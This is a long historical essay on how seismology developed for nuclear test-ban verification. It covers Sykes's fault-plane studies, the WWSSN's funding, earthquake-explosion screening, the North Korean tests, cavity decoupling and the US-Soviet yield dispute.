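Sykes (1967), in *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges*, applied this to 17 earthquakes between March 1962 and March 1966, using records from the standard network, about 25 Canadian stations and about 20 that worked with Lamont. Ten of the earthquakes lay on fracture zones. In each case, one of the two planes ran almost parallel to the fracture zone, so he took it to be the fault. The Romanche trench in the Atlantic, for example, runs at about 80 degrees from north, and the plane at 87.

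In all ten earthquakes, the fault slipped in the direction Wilson predicted. The result for one, on the Eltanin fracture zone in the South Pacific, was weaker because the earthquake was too small and remote to give a unique answer. To determine the direction, Sykes had to assume that the fault was steep, slipped sideways and ran parallel to the fracture zone. Some of the transform faults in the sample slip to the left and others to the right, so a general tendency to slip one way could not explain the match. Six of the other seven earthquakes, on ridge crests and their extensions into Africa and the Arctic, showed the crust being stretched, as spreading would require.

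Fewer than 1 percent of Sykes's readings contradicted the pattern, against 15 to 20 percent in many earlier studies. The network accounted for only part of this improvement. The seismologists William Stauder and G. A. Bollinger had used its records for seven of the same earthquakes, and 5 to 30 percent of their readings contradicted the pattern. Their results mostly agreed with Sykes's to within about 15 degrees, but they had not noticed that the sideways-slipping earthquakes were on fracture zones. Sykes read every record himself, relied mainly on the long-period ones and had Wilson's hypothesis in mind.

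Standard equipment also made mistakes easier to find. Four stations kept reporting the opposite first motion from their neighbours. The data centre confirmed that three of them had reversed polarity, so up appeared as down, and technicians corrected this on maintenance visits. In the old system of mixed instruments and published bulletins, researchers could easily have mistaken such an error for a real difference in the Earth.

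First motion worked much better here than it had for telling explosions from earthquakes. The earthquakes Sykes studied were mostly around magnitude 6, and their waves were nearly 20 times larger than those at the magnitude 4.75 limit once considered for a test ban.

### The seismic case for plate tectonics

The following year Isacks, Oliver and Sykes (1968), in *Seismology and the New Global Tectonics*, extended the test to the whole Earth. Xavier Le Pichon, another Lamont scientist, had divided the Earth's surface into six rigid blocks and calculated how they move relative to one another, using magnetic and topographic data from the ridges where the blocks separate. If the model was right, it should also predict the direction of slip in earthquakes elsewhere, including at the deep ocean trenches where blocks collide.

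The three seismologists compared its predictions with about a hundred earthquakes around the world and found that the two agreed remarkably well. They also explained that earthquakes can occur as deep as 700 kilometres, where rock should normally be too hot to break, because a cold slab of the Earth's outer layer sinks into the mantle at the trenches. In one part of the Tonga trench, where earthquakes could be located very precisely, they lay in a zone less than about 20 kilometres thick.

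Some of the agreement was built in, because Le Pichon's blocks partly followed the known earthquake belts. The directions of slip were a more independent test. Isacks and colleagues looked for seismological evidence against the theory and reported none, but they acknowledged their own preference: "Few scientific papers are completely objective and impartial; this one is not." In *Comments on paper by B. Isacks, J. Oliver, and L. R. Sykes* (1969), Charles Richter, who had devised the magnitude scale, thought the paper valuable but saw significant questions about Japan and the mountain belt from the Alps to Asia. Le Pichon recalled in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that scientists had set awkward observations aside until someone could explain them.

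### What would have happened without the network

The idea of plate tectonics came from outside the network. Hess, Dietz and Wilson had published its main parts by 1965, and the strongest early evidence came from ships towing magnetometers. New sea floor records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field reverses from time to time, so spreading leaves matching magnetic stripes on both sides of a ridge. Sykes cited this evidence at the start of his paper as strong support for spreading. Okal likewise writes that scientists formed the theory without knowing how the large earthquakes at plate boundaries slip, and that the network then allowed an independent check.

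Part of the seismological evidence was also older than the network. Wilson's theory predicted that earthquakes on a fracture zone would occur almost entirely between the two ridge crests. Sykes had seen this pattern in his earlier work, and the earthquakes he relocated for the 1967 paper went back to 1955, six years before the first standard station opened.

The directions of slip, by contrast, were hard to determine before the network. Seismologists had published about 30 solutions for earthquakes on the ridges and their extensions, but a 1964 review concluded that almost all were ambiguous. L. A. Misharina, who published in the Soviet Academy's bulletin, had analyzed 13 earthquakes on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, mostly from other people's readings, and found sideways slip that only loosely matched the fracture zones. With the new instruments, Sykes could use earthquakes as small as magnitude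 6. Earthquakes of magnitude 7 occur on the ridges only once every few years, so waiting for ten that large on fracture zones might have taken decades.

Better instruments would probably have arrived anyway, but more slowly. Canada based its national network on the station it had run at Resolute in the Arctic in 1957–58, with long-period instruments of a Columbia design, according to the Government of Canada's *National Seismograph Network (1971)*. It completed the network in 1971. Separate national networks might have given Sykes his ten earthquakes by the mid-1970s, though he would have had to ask each country for its records. By then, the magnetic evidence would very likely have persuaded most geologists. Vela's $9 million brought a decisive test forward by perhaps five to ten years and made the data available to everyone at once.

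### Why a scientific reward brought people in

Few seismologists in 1960 had chosen their career to police a treaty, but the network gave them a reason to work with Vela's instruments. The survey placed most of the stations at institutions that were already interested in seismology or seemed likely to become interested. These hosts ran the equipment and sent in the records, and in return they received modern instruments and access to everyone else's data. The National Academies credit the network with stimulating research at institutions that had lacked modern equipment.

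A network built only for intelligence could have recorded the same waves, but university scientists could have published little from it. The skills needed to study earthquakes and explosions also overlap heavily. Someone who can locate an earthquake under the Atlantic, measure its surface waves and spot a miswired station can use the same skills to analyze an explosion in Kazakhstan.

Sykes's career shows how government funding for basic research could produce an expert on test bans. Vela Uniform paid for part of his 1967 study of the sea floor through an Air Force contract, although the paper does not discuss nuclear tests. He told Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory that he had begun with natural earthquakes and gradually became involved in monitoring as he learned more about it. He later helped improve the monitoring of Russian and then Chinese explosions, and spoke at five or more congressional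 hearings.

One career cannot show how often this happened, and Sykes is an unusually favourable example. Many users of the network must have studied earthquakes without ever thinking about treaties. Scientific interest can also draw researchers away from the sponsor's problem, since large earthquakes are the most useful for studying plates, while small events are the hard part of verifying a test ban. This network was designed to serve both purposes. According to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* (2019), its designers shaped the instruments' response to pick up surface waves from very small events, which helped to distinguish earthquakes from explosions. The scientific by-product recruited people for verification because the same record was useful for both. A sponsor that added an unrelated scientific project to its programme could not expect the same result.

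### Who pays for a shared instrument

The Defense Department stopped paying for the network around the time Sykes published his paper in April 1967. Vela had treated the network as a research project to build and hand over, but Congress did not give the civilian agency that ran it enough money to keep it going. The National Science Foundation provided $283,500 a year, and the operators cut back on maintenance and calibration.

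The network moved to the US Geological Survey in 1973 without a secure budget. The Survey asked for direct funding for fiscal year 1976, but the Department of the Interior removed the item. The following year the department supported the request, but the White House budget office deleted it. By then, technicians had not visited three-quarters of the stations for five years, and the quality of the records was starting to decline. The National Academies panel that reported this wanted at least $860,000 a year, less than a tenth of what Vela had spent to set up the network.

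To save money, the data centre replaced the 70-millimetre chips from July 1978 with microfiches that each held 24 records. Okal describes the new copies as noticeably poorer, with some distorted, and says researchers lacked printers that could enlarge them to full size. The records became harder to use, which hastened the network's decline. Calibration and copying had made the network more than a collection of seismographs, but they were also the easiest things to cut because the stations kept recording without them.

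In 1984 a group of American universities whose scientists used the old network, organised as the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology, proposed replacing it with 150 digital stations, along with a data centre and a pool of portable instruments. The proposal led to the Global Seismographic Network, which dates from 1988. The new instruments could record much slower vibrations than the old ones, and seismologists no longer had to convert film traces into numbers by hand.

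The network now has roughly 150 stations and releases its data publicly in real time, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Global Seismology* (2025). The National Science Foundation and the Geological Survey run it jointly, so it no longer depends on a defence programme. Some of its stations also serve the International Monitoring System. It has instruments in the deserts of western China, and in 2024 its operators built a new station in Uzbekistan, which was closed to the original network as part of the Soviet Union.

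## Turning research into a monitoring capability

Seismologists needed comparable records of slow seismic waves from many places to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the standard stations supplied them. British seismologists were still using those records half a century later. *Electronic Supplement to mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited*, by Selby, Marshall and Bower, lists magnitudes from the old network among the data behind a method that the test ban's monitors use today.

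### Ruling out earthquakes

The International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyses the records of the International Monitoring System, typically lists 34,000 to 39,000 events a year. It removes those that almost certainly were not explosions and leaves governments to judge whether any of the rest were.

Seismologists can screen out some events by their location. An explosion under the deep ocean would send strong sound waves through the water, so an event beneath the sea bed without such waves is probably an earthquake. They can screen out others by depth, because nobody can drill much deeper than 12 kilometres. To estimate depth, they use the part of the P-wave that travels up from the source, reflects off the surface and arrives slightly after the direct wave. A longer delay means a deeper source. The GNOME explosion had shown how wrong a depth estimate can be, so each estimate needs an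 allowance for error. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* describes a trial of such rules, with error allowances, on more than 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997.

The Geneva experts relied on first motion, which is not among the criteria the data centre scores today. The most important test for shallow events on land compares surface waves with body waves.

### Why explosions make weak surface waves

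Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures fast vibrations and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures slow ones. An explosion pushes outwards from one point for a fraction of a second, while an earthquake with the same mb shears the rock along an extended fault and takes longer. Explosions are therefore much richer in short-period energy (Woods, Kedar and Helmberger, 1993, *ML:Mo as a Regional Seismic Discriminant*), and their Ms is low for their mb. Deep earthquakes also produce weak surface waves and can be mistaken for explosions, so analysts comparing the two magnitudes also need an estimate of depth.

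This explanation is incomplete. Neil Selby of Blacknest, the seismology group of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, wrote in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015) that the method rests on a long record of observation and that its physical basis was still not fully understood.

In a hypothetical example, an explosion and two earthquakes all have an mb of 5.0. *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis* (Anderson and Selby, 2012) gives an average Ms − mb of −1.4 for explosions, so the explosion should have an Ms of about 3.6. In the Nevada data, the surface waves of earthquakes were on average a little over six times larger than those of explosions, which adds 0.8 to the magnitude and gives the first earthquake an Ms of 4.4. The second earthquake has surface waves ten times larger than the explosion's, so its Ms is 4.6.

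Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023), in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*, give the data centre's rule. It screens out an event, meaning that it removes it from the list of possible explosions, if

mb − Ms + 1.96σ < 0.64

where σ is the uncertainty of the measured difference. With no uncertainty, the line for these three events would be at Ms = 4.36. With a σ of 0.1, an event needs an Ms of at least about 4.56. The second earthquake passes and comes off the list. The first stays on it, as does the explosion, which is almost a whole unit below the required value.

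So the rule keeps many ordinary earthquakes on the list of possible explosions. This is deliberate, because discarding a real explosion is a worse mistake than keeping an earthquake. A May 2020 event of mb 4.7 at an iron mine in Kiruna, Sweden, also stayed on the list, although geophones at the mine recorded some 80,000 aftershocks.

### The North Korean tests

Until North Korea began testing, seismologists regarded comparing surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with body-wave magnitude (mb) as a highly reliable way to tell earthquakes from explosions. At the time, the data centre used a steeper line, which Koch gives in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event* as Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2. An event above the line looked like an earthquake.

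| Test | mb | Ms | Old line | Present line, before the error allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.46 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.43 | 3.86 |

The first test fell almost exactly on the old line, and the second, in 2009, fell on the earthquake side. Only the allowance for measurement error kept the second test on the list of possible explosions. Koch checked whether bad readings had caused this result. He found one spurious station and added seven stations that the data centre had not used. The average Ms rose to 3.74, and German stations gave a value 0.1 higher still, so the better data made the explosion look more like an earthquake.

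*Exploitation of the IMS and Other Data for a Comprehensive Advanced Analysis* (Murphy, Kohl and colleagues, 2010) calculated a yield for North Korea's 2009 test of 2.2 kilotons from one estimate of its body waves and 32 kilotons from its surface waves. An explosion can release strain already stored in the surrounding rock, which may strengthen the surface waves, but the paper estimated that this added only 0.06 to the surface-wave magnitude. It called the discrepancy "a troubling unexplained anomaly". *Effects of Secondary Sources of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Xu, Ni and colleagues) later suggested that large explosions damage the rock in a way that weakens their surface waves, and that North Korea's smaller tests did too little damage for this to happen.

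Selby, with Peter Marshall and David Bowers, re-examined the method in *mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited* (2012) and recommended a slope of one instead of 1.25. The old and present lines cross at an mb of about 6.2. Below that, the present line is higher, by more than 0.4 at the magnitude of the 2009 test, so both North Korean tests fall clearly on the explosion side.

A second mistake was statistical. Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011), in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms*, distinguish noise at a single station from errors common to all stations, such as a wrong assumption about the rock at the source. Averaging more stations reduces the noise but leaves the common error untouched. In Anderson and Selby's version, the variance is 0.15 for the common error and 0.1 divided by the number of stations for the noise. For the 2009 test they used 27 stations, an mb of 4.62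 and an Ms of 3.687:

- The difference Ms − mb is −0.93, which is 0.47 above the explosion average of −1.4.
- The standard error is √(0.15 + 0.1/27), or 0.39, so the test is only 1.2 standard errors from the average.
- Without the common error, the standard error would be 0.06 and the same test would be more than seven standard errors away.

An analyst who ignored the common error would have concluded with near certainty that a real nuclear explosion was not one, and data from more stations would have increased that confidence. Changing the slope did not fix this. Anderson and colleagues calibrated their formula on 59 explosions and 129 other events, leaving out the 2009 test, but they were looking for a formula that would work on that test. Its success there is therefore weaker evidence than success on an explosion nobody had yet seen.

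The more cautious line probably increased the share of events that the data centre tested but could not screen out. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, reports that this share was about 4 percent in 2009, 10 percent in 2010 and 14 percent by 2012.

Another method easily identified both tests. It compares the P-wave at nearby stations with Lg, a train of shear waves trapped in the Earth's crust. At seven to nine cycles per second, an explosion's P-wave is much larger relative to its Lg than an earthquake's is. In 2004, two years before the first test, some of Murphy's colleagues had calibrated this ratio on about 400 earthquakes and presumed mine blasts around the Korean peninsula. They therefore already knew what ordinary earthquakes there looked like when North Korea tested, and the method was ready to use.

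It also shows that the capability is local. Only four stations gave a usable ratio in 2009, all within about 600 kilometres. Lg fades where its path crosses thin oceanic crust, so stations in Japan did not record it. The data centre calculates such ratios, and governments can use them, but the centre does not screen events with them because the treaty's technical working group judged that doing so might remove a real explosion.

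### Adding up faint signals

An array is a group of seismometers that analysts treat as one instrument. A P-wave reaches each sensor at a slightly different time, so analysts shift the records to line up the wave and then add them. With N sensors, the signal becomes N times larger, while the noise grows only by √N because it differs from sensor to sensor and partly cancels. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by √N. A hundred sensors would ideally give a tenfold gain, equivalent to one unit of magnitude.

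In practice, an array improves the signal-to-noise ratio by less than the square root of the number of sensors. The Berkner Panel's plan for ten times as many seismometers at each post should have improved the ratio by √10, or about 3.2, but the panel expected at most 2.5. Sensors close together record some of the same noise, and sensors far apart record different versions of the signal because the rock beneath them differs. The time shifts between sensors also show which direction the wave came from and roughly how far away it started.

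The Large Aperture Seismic Array in Montana had 525 seismometers in 21 clusters across about 200 kilometres. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna) describes a 1968 agreement under which ARPA paid for a smaller successor in south-eastern Norway, where the geology favoured recording Soviet tests. The Norwegian array had 22 clusters across 110 kilometres, each with six short-period seismometers and one long-period seismometer. Its 132 short-period seismometers would ideally improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 11.

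In April 1976 ARPA told the Norwegians that it planned to shrink the array because it now preferred a worldwide network of single stations. NORSAR's staff and American colleagues responded by designing a much smaller array to detect high-frequency vibrations from events up to 3,000 kilometres away. It opened in 1985 as NORESS and became the model for arrays in other countries. Ringdal and colleagues, who worked at NORSAR, call it a game changer, and the copies abroad support their view. Seismologists who had doubted the giant arrays were right about the size, but the small array's designers had learned the technique on a large one. The original array also lasted, and in 2000 it became the first certified facility of the International Monitoring System.

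### Salmon and Sterling

Theory alone could not settle the argument about decoupling. Albert Latter got his factor of 300 by comparing a calculated explosion in a salt cavity with the RAINIER test in tuff, a different rock. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* describes Cowboy, the first experimental check. Researchers set off eight chemical explosions in two spherical holes in a salt dome and nine more packed tightly in the salt for comparison. Decoupling worked, but the charges were chemical, not nuclear, and most recordings were made less than seven kilometres away.

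The nuclear version took two explosions in the Tatum salt dome in Mississippi. The United States fired the first, Salmon, on 22 October 1964, according to EECAP's *Salmon Nuclear Explosion Site*. CLUI's *Salmon and Sterling Nuclear Test Sites, Mississippi* gives its yield as 5.3 kilotons and places it at the bottom of a sealed shaft 2,710 feet (826 metres) deep. Salmon was fully coupled, so the surrounding salt carried the whole shock, and it left a cavity about 17 metres in radius. On 3 December 1966 the United States fired Sterling, of about 0.38 kilotons, inside that cavity. Seismologists compared Sterling's signals with Salmon's and with those of a chemical charge of about two tons in a nearby hole, according to USGS's *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967).

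The cavity reduced the signal by a factor of about 70, or 1.8 units of magnitude. Latter's estimate had been too high, but the government panel's estimate of a factor of ten had been further off. A later American test, MILL YARD, gave a similar reduction in a cavity that miners had dug in tuff, so the effect did not require salt or a cavity made by a nuclear explosion. According to *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt*, the Soviet Union ran its own pair of explosions at Azgir, firing the second in a salt dome in 1976 at the same depth as the first in 1971.

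The result was awkward for supporters of a ban because it confirmed that decoupling was physically possible. It also replaced estimates that had differed by a factor of 30 with a measurement. Few later questions in the test ban debate could be answered so directly by experiment, and governments could answer this one only by exploding nuclear devices, which a comprehensive ban would forbid.

### What the network can do now

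The Geneva experts planned their network to detect explosions of one kiloton. By early 1963, distant stations could detect events of magnitude 4.0, which Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues, in *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline*, equate with 0.25 to 0.4 kilotons for a coupled explosion in hard rock. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) puts the present network's worldwide detection threshold at about 100 tons of TNT (0.1 kilotons), and lower in some regions. The threshold is far lower around North Korea's test site. After a Swedish researcher suggested that North Korea had secretly tested in April and May 2010, Richards (2015) and colleagues searched the records for the five days in question and ruled out any coupled explosion above about one ton.

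Analysts can miss events even when the signals are on record. In September 2024 the treaty organisation compared its analysts' bulletin for three days with a second one it produced independently weeks later. The first bulletin contained 61 of 63 events above magnitude 4.0, or 96.8 percent, against a target of 98 percent, and 92.3 percent of events above 3.5.

Inspectors need an area small enough to search, so the treaty's inspection rules call for a location uncertainty of less than 1,000 square kilometres on land. The data centre located North Korea's 2006 test with an uncertainty of 879 square kilometres, using 22 stations, and its 2009 test with an uncertainty of 265 square kilometres, using 56. Murphy and colleagues matched the waveforms of the two tests and placed the second about 2.5 kilometres from the first, with an uncertainty below 0.2 square kilometres. This method works only where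 there is an earlier event of known position for comparison.

Monitoring networks can still detect smaller explosions than they can identify. In early 1959 the American negotiators thought the Geneva network could identify 90 percent of events only at about 20 kilotons. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* of 1997 considered detection, location and identification all straightforward above magnitude 4.5, given enough stations, but called for research on events between 2.0 and 4.5. The treaty organisation now says it can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes, five times the worldwide detection threshold. That is a 40-fold improvement on the 1959 figure, although the two claims use different measures of confidence.

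Seismologists answered the negotiators' question. Monitors will very probably detect an ordinary underground explosion of a kiloton or more, locate it well enough for an inspection and recognise it, with help from nearby stations. This is strong evidence that money and data can produce a capability. However, seismologists had to make corrections, and the largest followed two tests by a country whose explosions nobody had studied.

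### Small and hidden tests

Smaller events are more numerous and harder to judge. Fewer stations record them, and those stations are close by, where the crust complicates the waves. The data centre does not screen events below mb 3.5, which make up about 35 percent of its list. Another 19 percent have too little data to screen. The 14 percent that it tests and cannot screen out are roughly 5,000 events a year. Nearly all must be natural or industrial, but seismologists need other evidence to confirm it.

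They do not always agree. Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen published seismological evidence for a small North Korean nuclear test on 12 May 2010, a day outside the five that Richards had examined. *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* placed the event 4 to 10 kilometres from the 2009 test and found that its waves between 6 and 12 cycles per second looked more like an earthquake's. Both sides worked from published data, so other seismologists could check their findings, although such a small event provides little data.

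Decoupling raises the size of test that a state might hide. If the signal is roughly proportional to yield, Sterling's factor of 70 would make a seven-kiloton explosion look like one of 100 tons, the limit of worldwide detection. But a larger explosion needs a larger cavity. Scaling up from Sterling, the state would need a hole about 90 metres across and would have to remove some 380,000 cubic metres of salt unnoticed. Making the hole with a nuclear explosion, as Salmon did, would take about 100 kilotons, which monitoring networks worldwide would record. A one-kiloton test would need a hole less than 50 metres across, which would be much easier for a country with suitable salt and an experienced mining industry. The country would also have to keep radioactive gases from leaking out and guess how well its neighbours' seismometers work. Near North Korea, where the threshold was about one ton,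 the same factor would hide only about 70 tons.

On technical grounds, a treaty's parties should take seriously the possibility of a single hidden test of around a kiloton, at least in a region with few stations. A decoupled test of many kilotons is much less plausible, and a series of tests is riskier for the cheater because concealment could fail each time. According to the National Academies, the American goal for the comprehensive treaty was to monitor "a few kilotons, evasively tested" in selected areas, which is close to the yield at which these difficulties for a cheater begin. Weapons designers would have to judge how much a state could learn from a one-kiloton test, and opponents of a ban could always use the uncertainty to argue against it.

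Seismology offers almost no help with the smallest nuclear tests. The United States and most other nuclear-armed states interpret the treaty as banning any explosion with a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, however small. States can carry out such tests in underground chambers, usually inside a vessel strong enough to contain the explosion. The US government has alleged that Russia, and possibly China, has done so. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* notes that the present monitoring system has no robust way to check for these tests, and examines gamma-ray measurements as an alternative. More seismometers would not solve the problem, and monitors would probably need access to the test site.

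## Deciding what to publish and what to classify

A government that pays for verification research has to decide who may see the results. Publishing them lets outside scientists find mistakes, students learn from real data, and other governments check what they are told. Classifying them protects intelligence sources and data about the government's own weapons, and hides weaknesses in its sensors that a cheater could exploit. The United States did some of both in seismology. The two approaches can be compared because the government and seismologists working from published data both estimated the yields of the same Soviet tests. For more than a decade, the official estimates were much higher.

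### An open network beside a secret one

Anyone could order the WWSSN's records, and many scientists funded by Vela Uniform published in ordinary journals. The Air Force Technical Applications Center operated its own network for monitoring foreign tests and kept the data secret. A large explosion shakes seismometers all over the world, so both networks recorded the same Soviet tests. The government could not stop university seismologists from measuring these tests, so it could only withhold what they needed to interpret the measurements, above all the yields of most American tests and the constants in its own formula for calculating yield.

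Research on infrasound, the detection of explosions from very low-frequency sound in the air, was less open. In 1997 the National Academies found that the United States had only a few infrasound experts and almost no research facilities, and thought it would help if the government published basic information on its infrasound monitoring of the 1950s and 1960s. Secrecy meant that new researchers had to start without the old results. It was probably not the main reason for the field's decline, since the United States needed infrasound less once most atmospheric testing had stopped.

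The WWSSN's openness also had a limit, since the United States did not tell host countries the network's full surveillance purpose. It circulated a newsletter on the network's benefits to basic seismology, and every issue included a map that showed no stations in the Soviet Union.

The concealment probably made it easier to find hosts, because a neutral government could accept new seismographs for a university more readily than a listening post for American nuclear intelligence. Its drawbacks are harder to identify. France and French-speaking African countries stayed out, as the communist countries did, though the hidden purpose may not have been the reason. The purpose was also poorly hidden, since by 1961 Bates was describing Vela's instruments for other countries in print.

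The United States still risked that a host would learn the full purpose from a newspaper during a crisis, shut its station and encourage its neighbours to do the same. The open records limited this risk, because each host could see exactly what its station had supplied and could use everyone else's data. If the data had been secret too, the United States would have had nothing to show an angry host. A sponsor starting today would do better to state both purposes and accept losing a few sites.

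### Turning a magnitude into a yield

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 gave monitors a new task. An explosion near its limit of 150 kilotons is easy to detect and identify, so the difficulty was to measure how large it had been. Seismologists use the relation

mb = a + b log Y

Here a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the increase in magnitude when the yield Y grows tenfold. Seismologists find both by fitting a line to data from explosions of known yield. The United States derived its line from its own tests and some French tests in the Sahara, and classified its values of a and b, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress.

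A line fitted to Nevada explosions overstates the yield of explosions at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site. Western North America is geologically young and active, and the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P-wave's energy. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and absorbs much less. The same explosion therefore produces a stronger signal at distant stations if it takes place in Kazakhstan than if it takes place in Nevada.

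The published constants for the two sites, which Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, also use, lead to very different yields for an explosion with an mb of 6.1:

- Nevada (a = 3.92, b = 0.81): log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, so Y is about 490 kilotons.
- Semipalatinsk (a = 4.45, b = 0.75): log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, so Y is about 160 kilotons.

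On the first line, the Soviet explosion is more than three times the legal limit, while on the second it is so close to the limit that nobody could call it a violation, given the usual measurement error.

The Semipalatinsk constants come from a summary published in 1992, after the dispute was over. In the 1970s American seismologists had no explosions of known yield with which to calibrate the site, but they had some evidence that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields elsewhere. In 1965 the United States had fired an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, where the rock absorbs less energy than in Nevada, and the formula gave it a yield of 300 kilotons.

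The Soviet Union had provided an even earlier clue during the first test ban talks, when it reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had produced a signal equivalent to five kilotons under the conditions of the RAINIER test. Albert Latter wrote in October 1960 that he did not accept this "because they have not given any confirmatory details". Khalturin and colleagues consider the Soviet figure understandable, given what seismologists now know about the two test sites, but few details of the explosion emerged until the 1990s. Latter's complaint was fair, and by withholding the details the Soviet Union helped to obscure evidence that would later have been useful to it.

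### The charge that the Soviet Union was cheating

The treaty's drafters had foreseen the calibration problem. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that each side was to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area. But this exchange depended on ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty. The two governments exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years after they had begun observing the limit.

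Almost as soon as the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a "bias correction", a number to subtract before applying the American formula. But the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to be sure it didn't underestimate a Soviet test. As a result, a legal test near the limit would often look like a violation.

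The evidence for a larger correction was already public. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, write that Defense Department studies had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s and that the department had cleared them for open publication. Evernden had led some of those studies, so he was defending his own work. The government adopted a correction of 0.2 in 1977 despite evidence at the time for at least 0.4. Using the published Nevada constants, the estimated yield of the magnitude 6.1 explosion is about 280 kilotons with a correction of 0.2 and about 140 kilotons with Evernden and Marsh's preferred value of 0.45.

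The dispute affected arms control talks. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, the United States said in 1982 that it would not resume talks on a comprehensive test ban, citing problems with verification and possible Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Official reports repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations through most of the 1980s.

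Outside seismologists responded with a method that did not need the bias correction. Surface waves largely avoid the hot rock deep beneath Nevada, so one formula can work for hard-rock explosions at different sites. In 1984 Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes used surface waves to calibrate the P-wave magnitudes of Soviet tests. They found that the seven largest explosions since 1976 had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons.

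Evernden and Marsh applied a similar comparison to 33 Soviet explosions. When they used the Nevada formula without a correction, the yields estimated from P-waves were three to four times larger than those from surface waves. At Semipalatinsk, a correction of 0.45 made the two estimates agree, and a separate calculation from P-wave travel times also gave 0.45. The official correction of 0.2 was too small to make them agree.

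Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's estimates for the five largest recent explosions averaged about 175 kilotons, and the highest was about 195, well above the 150-kiloton limit. They thought local rock or a small error in the curves would explain this, but a sceptic could reply that they were treating an inconvenient result as an error. The Office of Technology Assessment offers a better answer. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, but so did about the same number of American tests measured in the same way. If a country often tests right at a limit, about half of the estimates for those tests will fall above it.

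Officials also misused the uncertainty in the estimates. They described it as a "factor of two", which means that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton explosion would measure 150 or less only about once in 40 times. A cheater could not choose the direction of the error, and a 300-kiloton test was just as likely to measure more than 600.

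The factor of two was also out of date, because it assumed that monitors used only P-waves. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of two, the random part of the combined uncertainty is a factor of 2 to the power of 1/√n, or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. The systematic error, as in the argument over North Korea's tests, remains until somebody calibrates the site.

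### How the official position changed

The government was divided in private. Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalled that the responsible agencies split three to three in 1987, when he was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. President Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge.

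The government raised the correction several times as evidence accumulated, but the accusation continued after the calculations behind it had been revised. In its 1990 report to Congress, the Bush administration no longer called violations likely and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. Hafemeister thought that this political shift had required the on-site measurements the two countries made in a joint experiment in 1988, but that such measurements should not have been necessary in "a more scientifically open environment". Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, calculated 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion from seismic waves alone, very close to the on-site result.

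Most of the people who tell this story had a stake in it. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so his later article does not independently confirm it, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had installed seismometers near the Soviet test site. Testimony from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory deserves more weight, because Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to excuse Soviet testing. Its director told Congress in 1985 that there was no evidence that the Soviets had cheated on the 150-kiloton limit, and the laboratory's later statistical study found the Soviet tests consistent with that limit.

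Hafemeister's account also suggests that secrecy was not the only problem. Three agencies with access to classified information reached the same conclusion as the outsiders, and the president overruled them. Hafemeister believed this was meant to relieve pressure to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete ban. Publishing a and b in 1977 might have embarrassed the administration, but the administration could still have made the accusation.

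Secrecy did make the accusation easier to sustain. In 1988, administration witnesses told a House committee that the Office of Technology Assessment's study was flawed, but they provided no technical evidence when the committee asked for it. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, had testified in 1986 that Evernden's main conclusion matched a recent change in the government's position. Censors removed his description of that position, and Evernden and Marsh had to guess the missing words.

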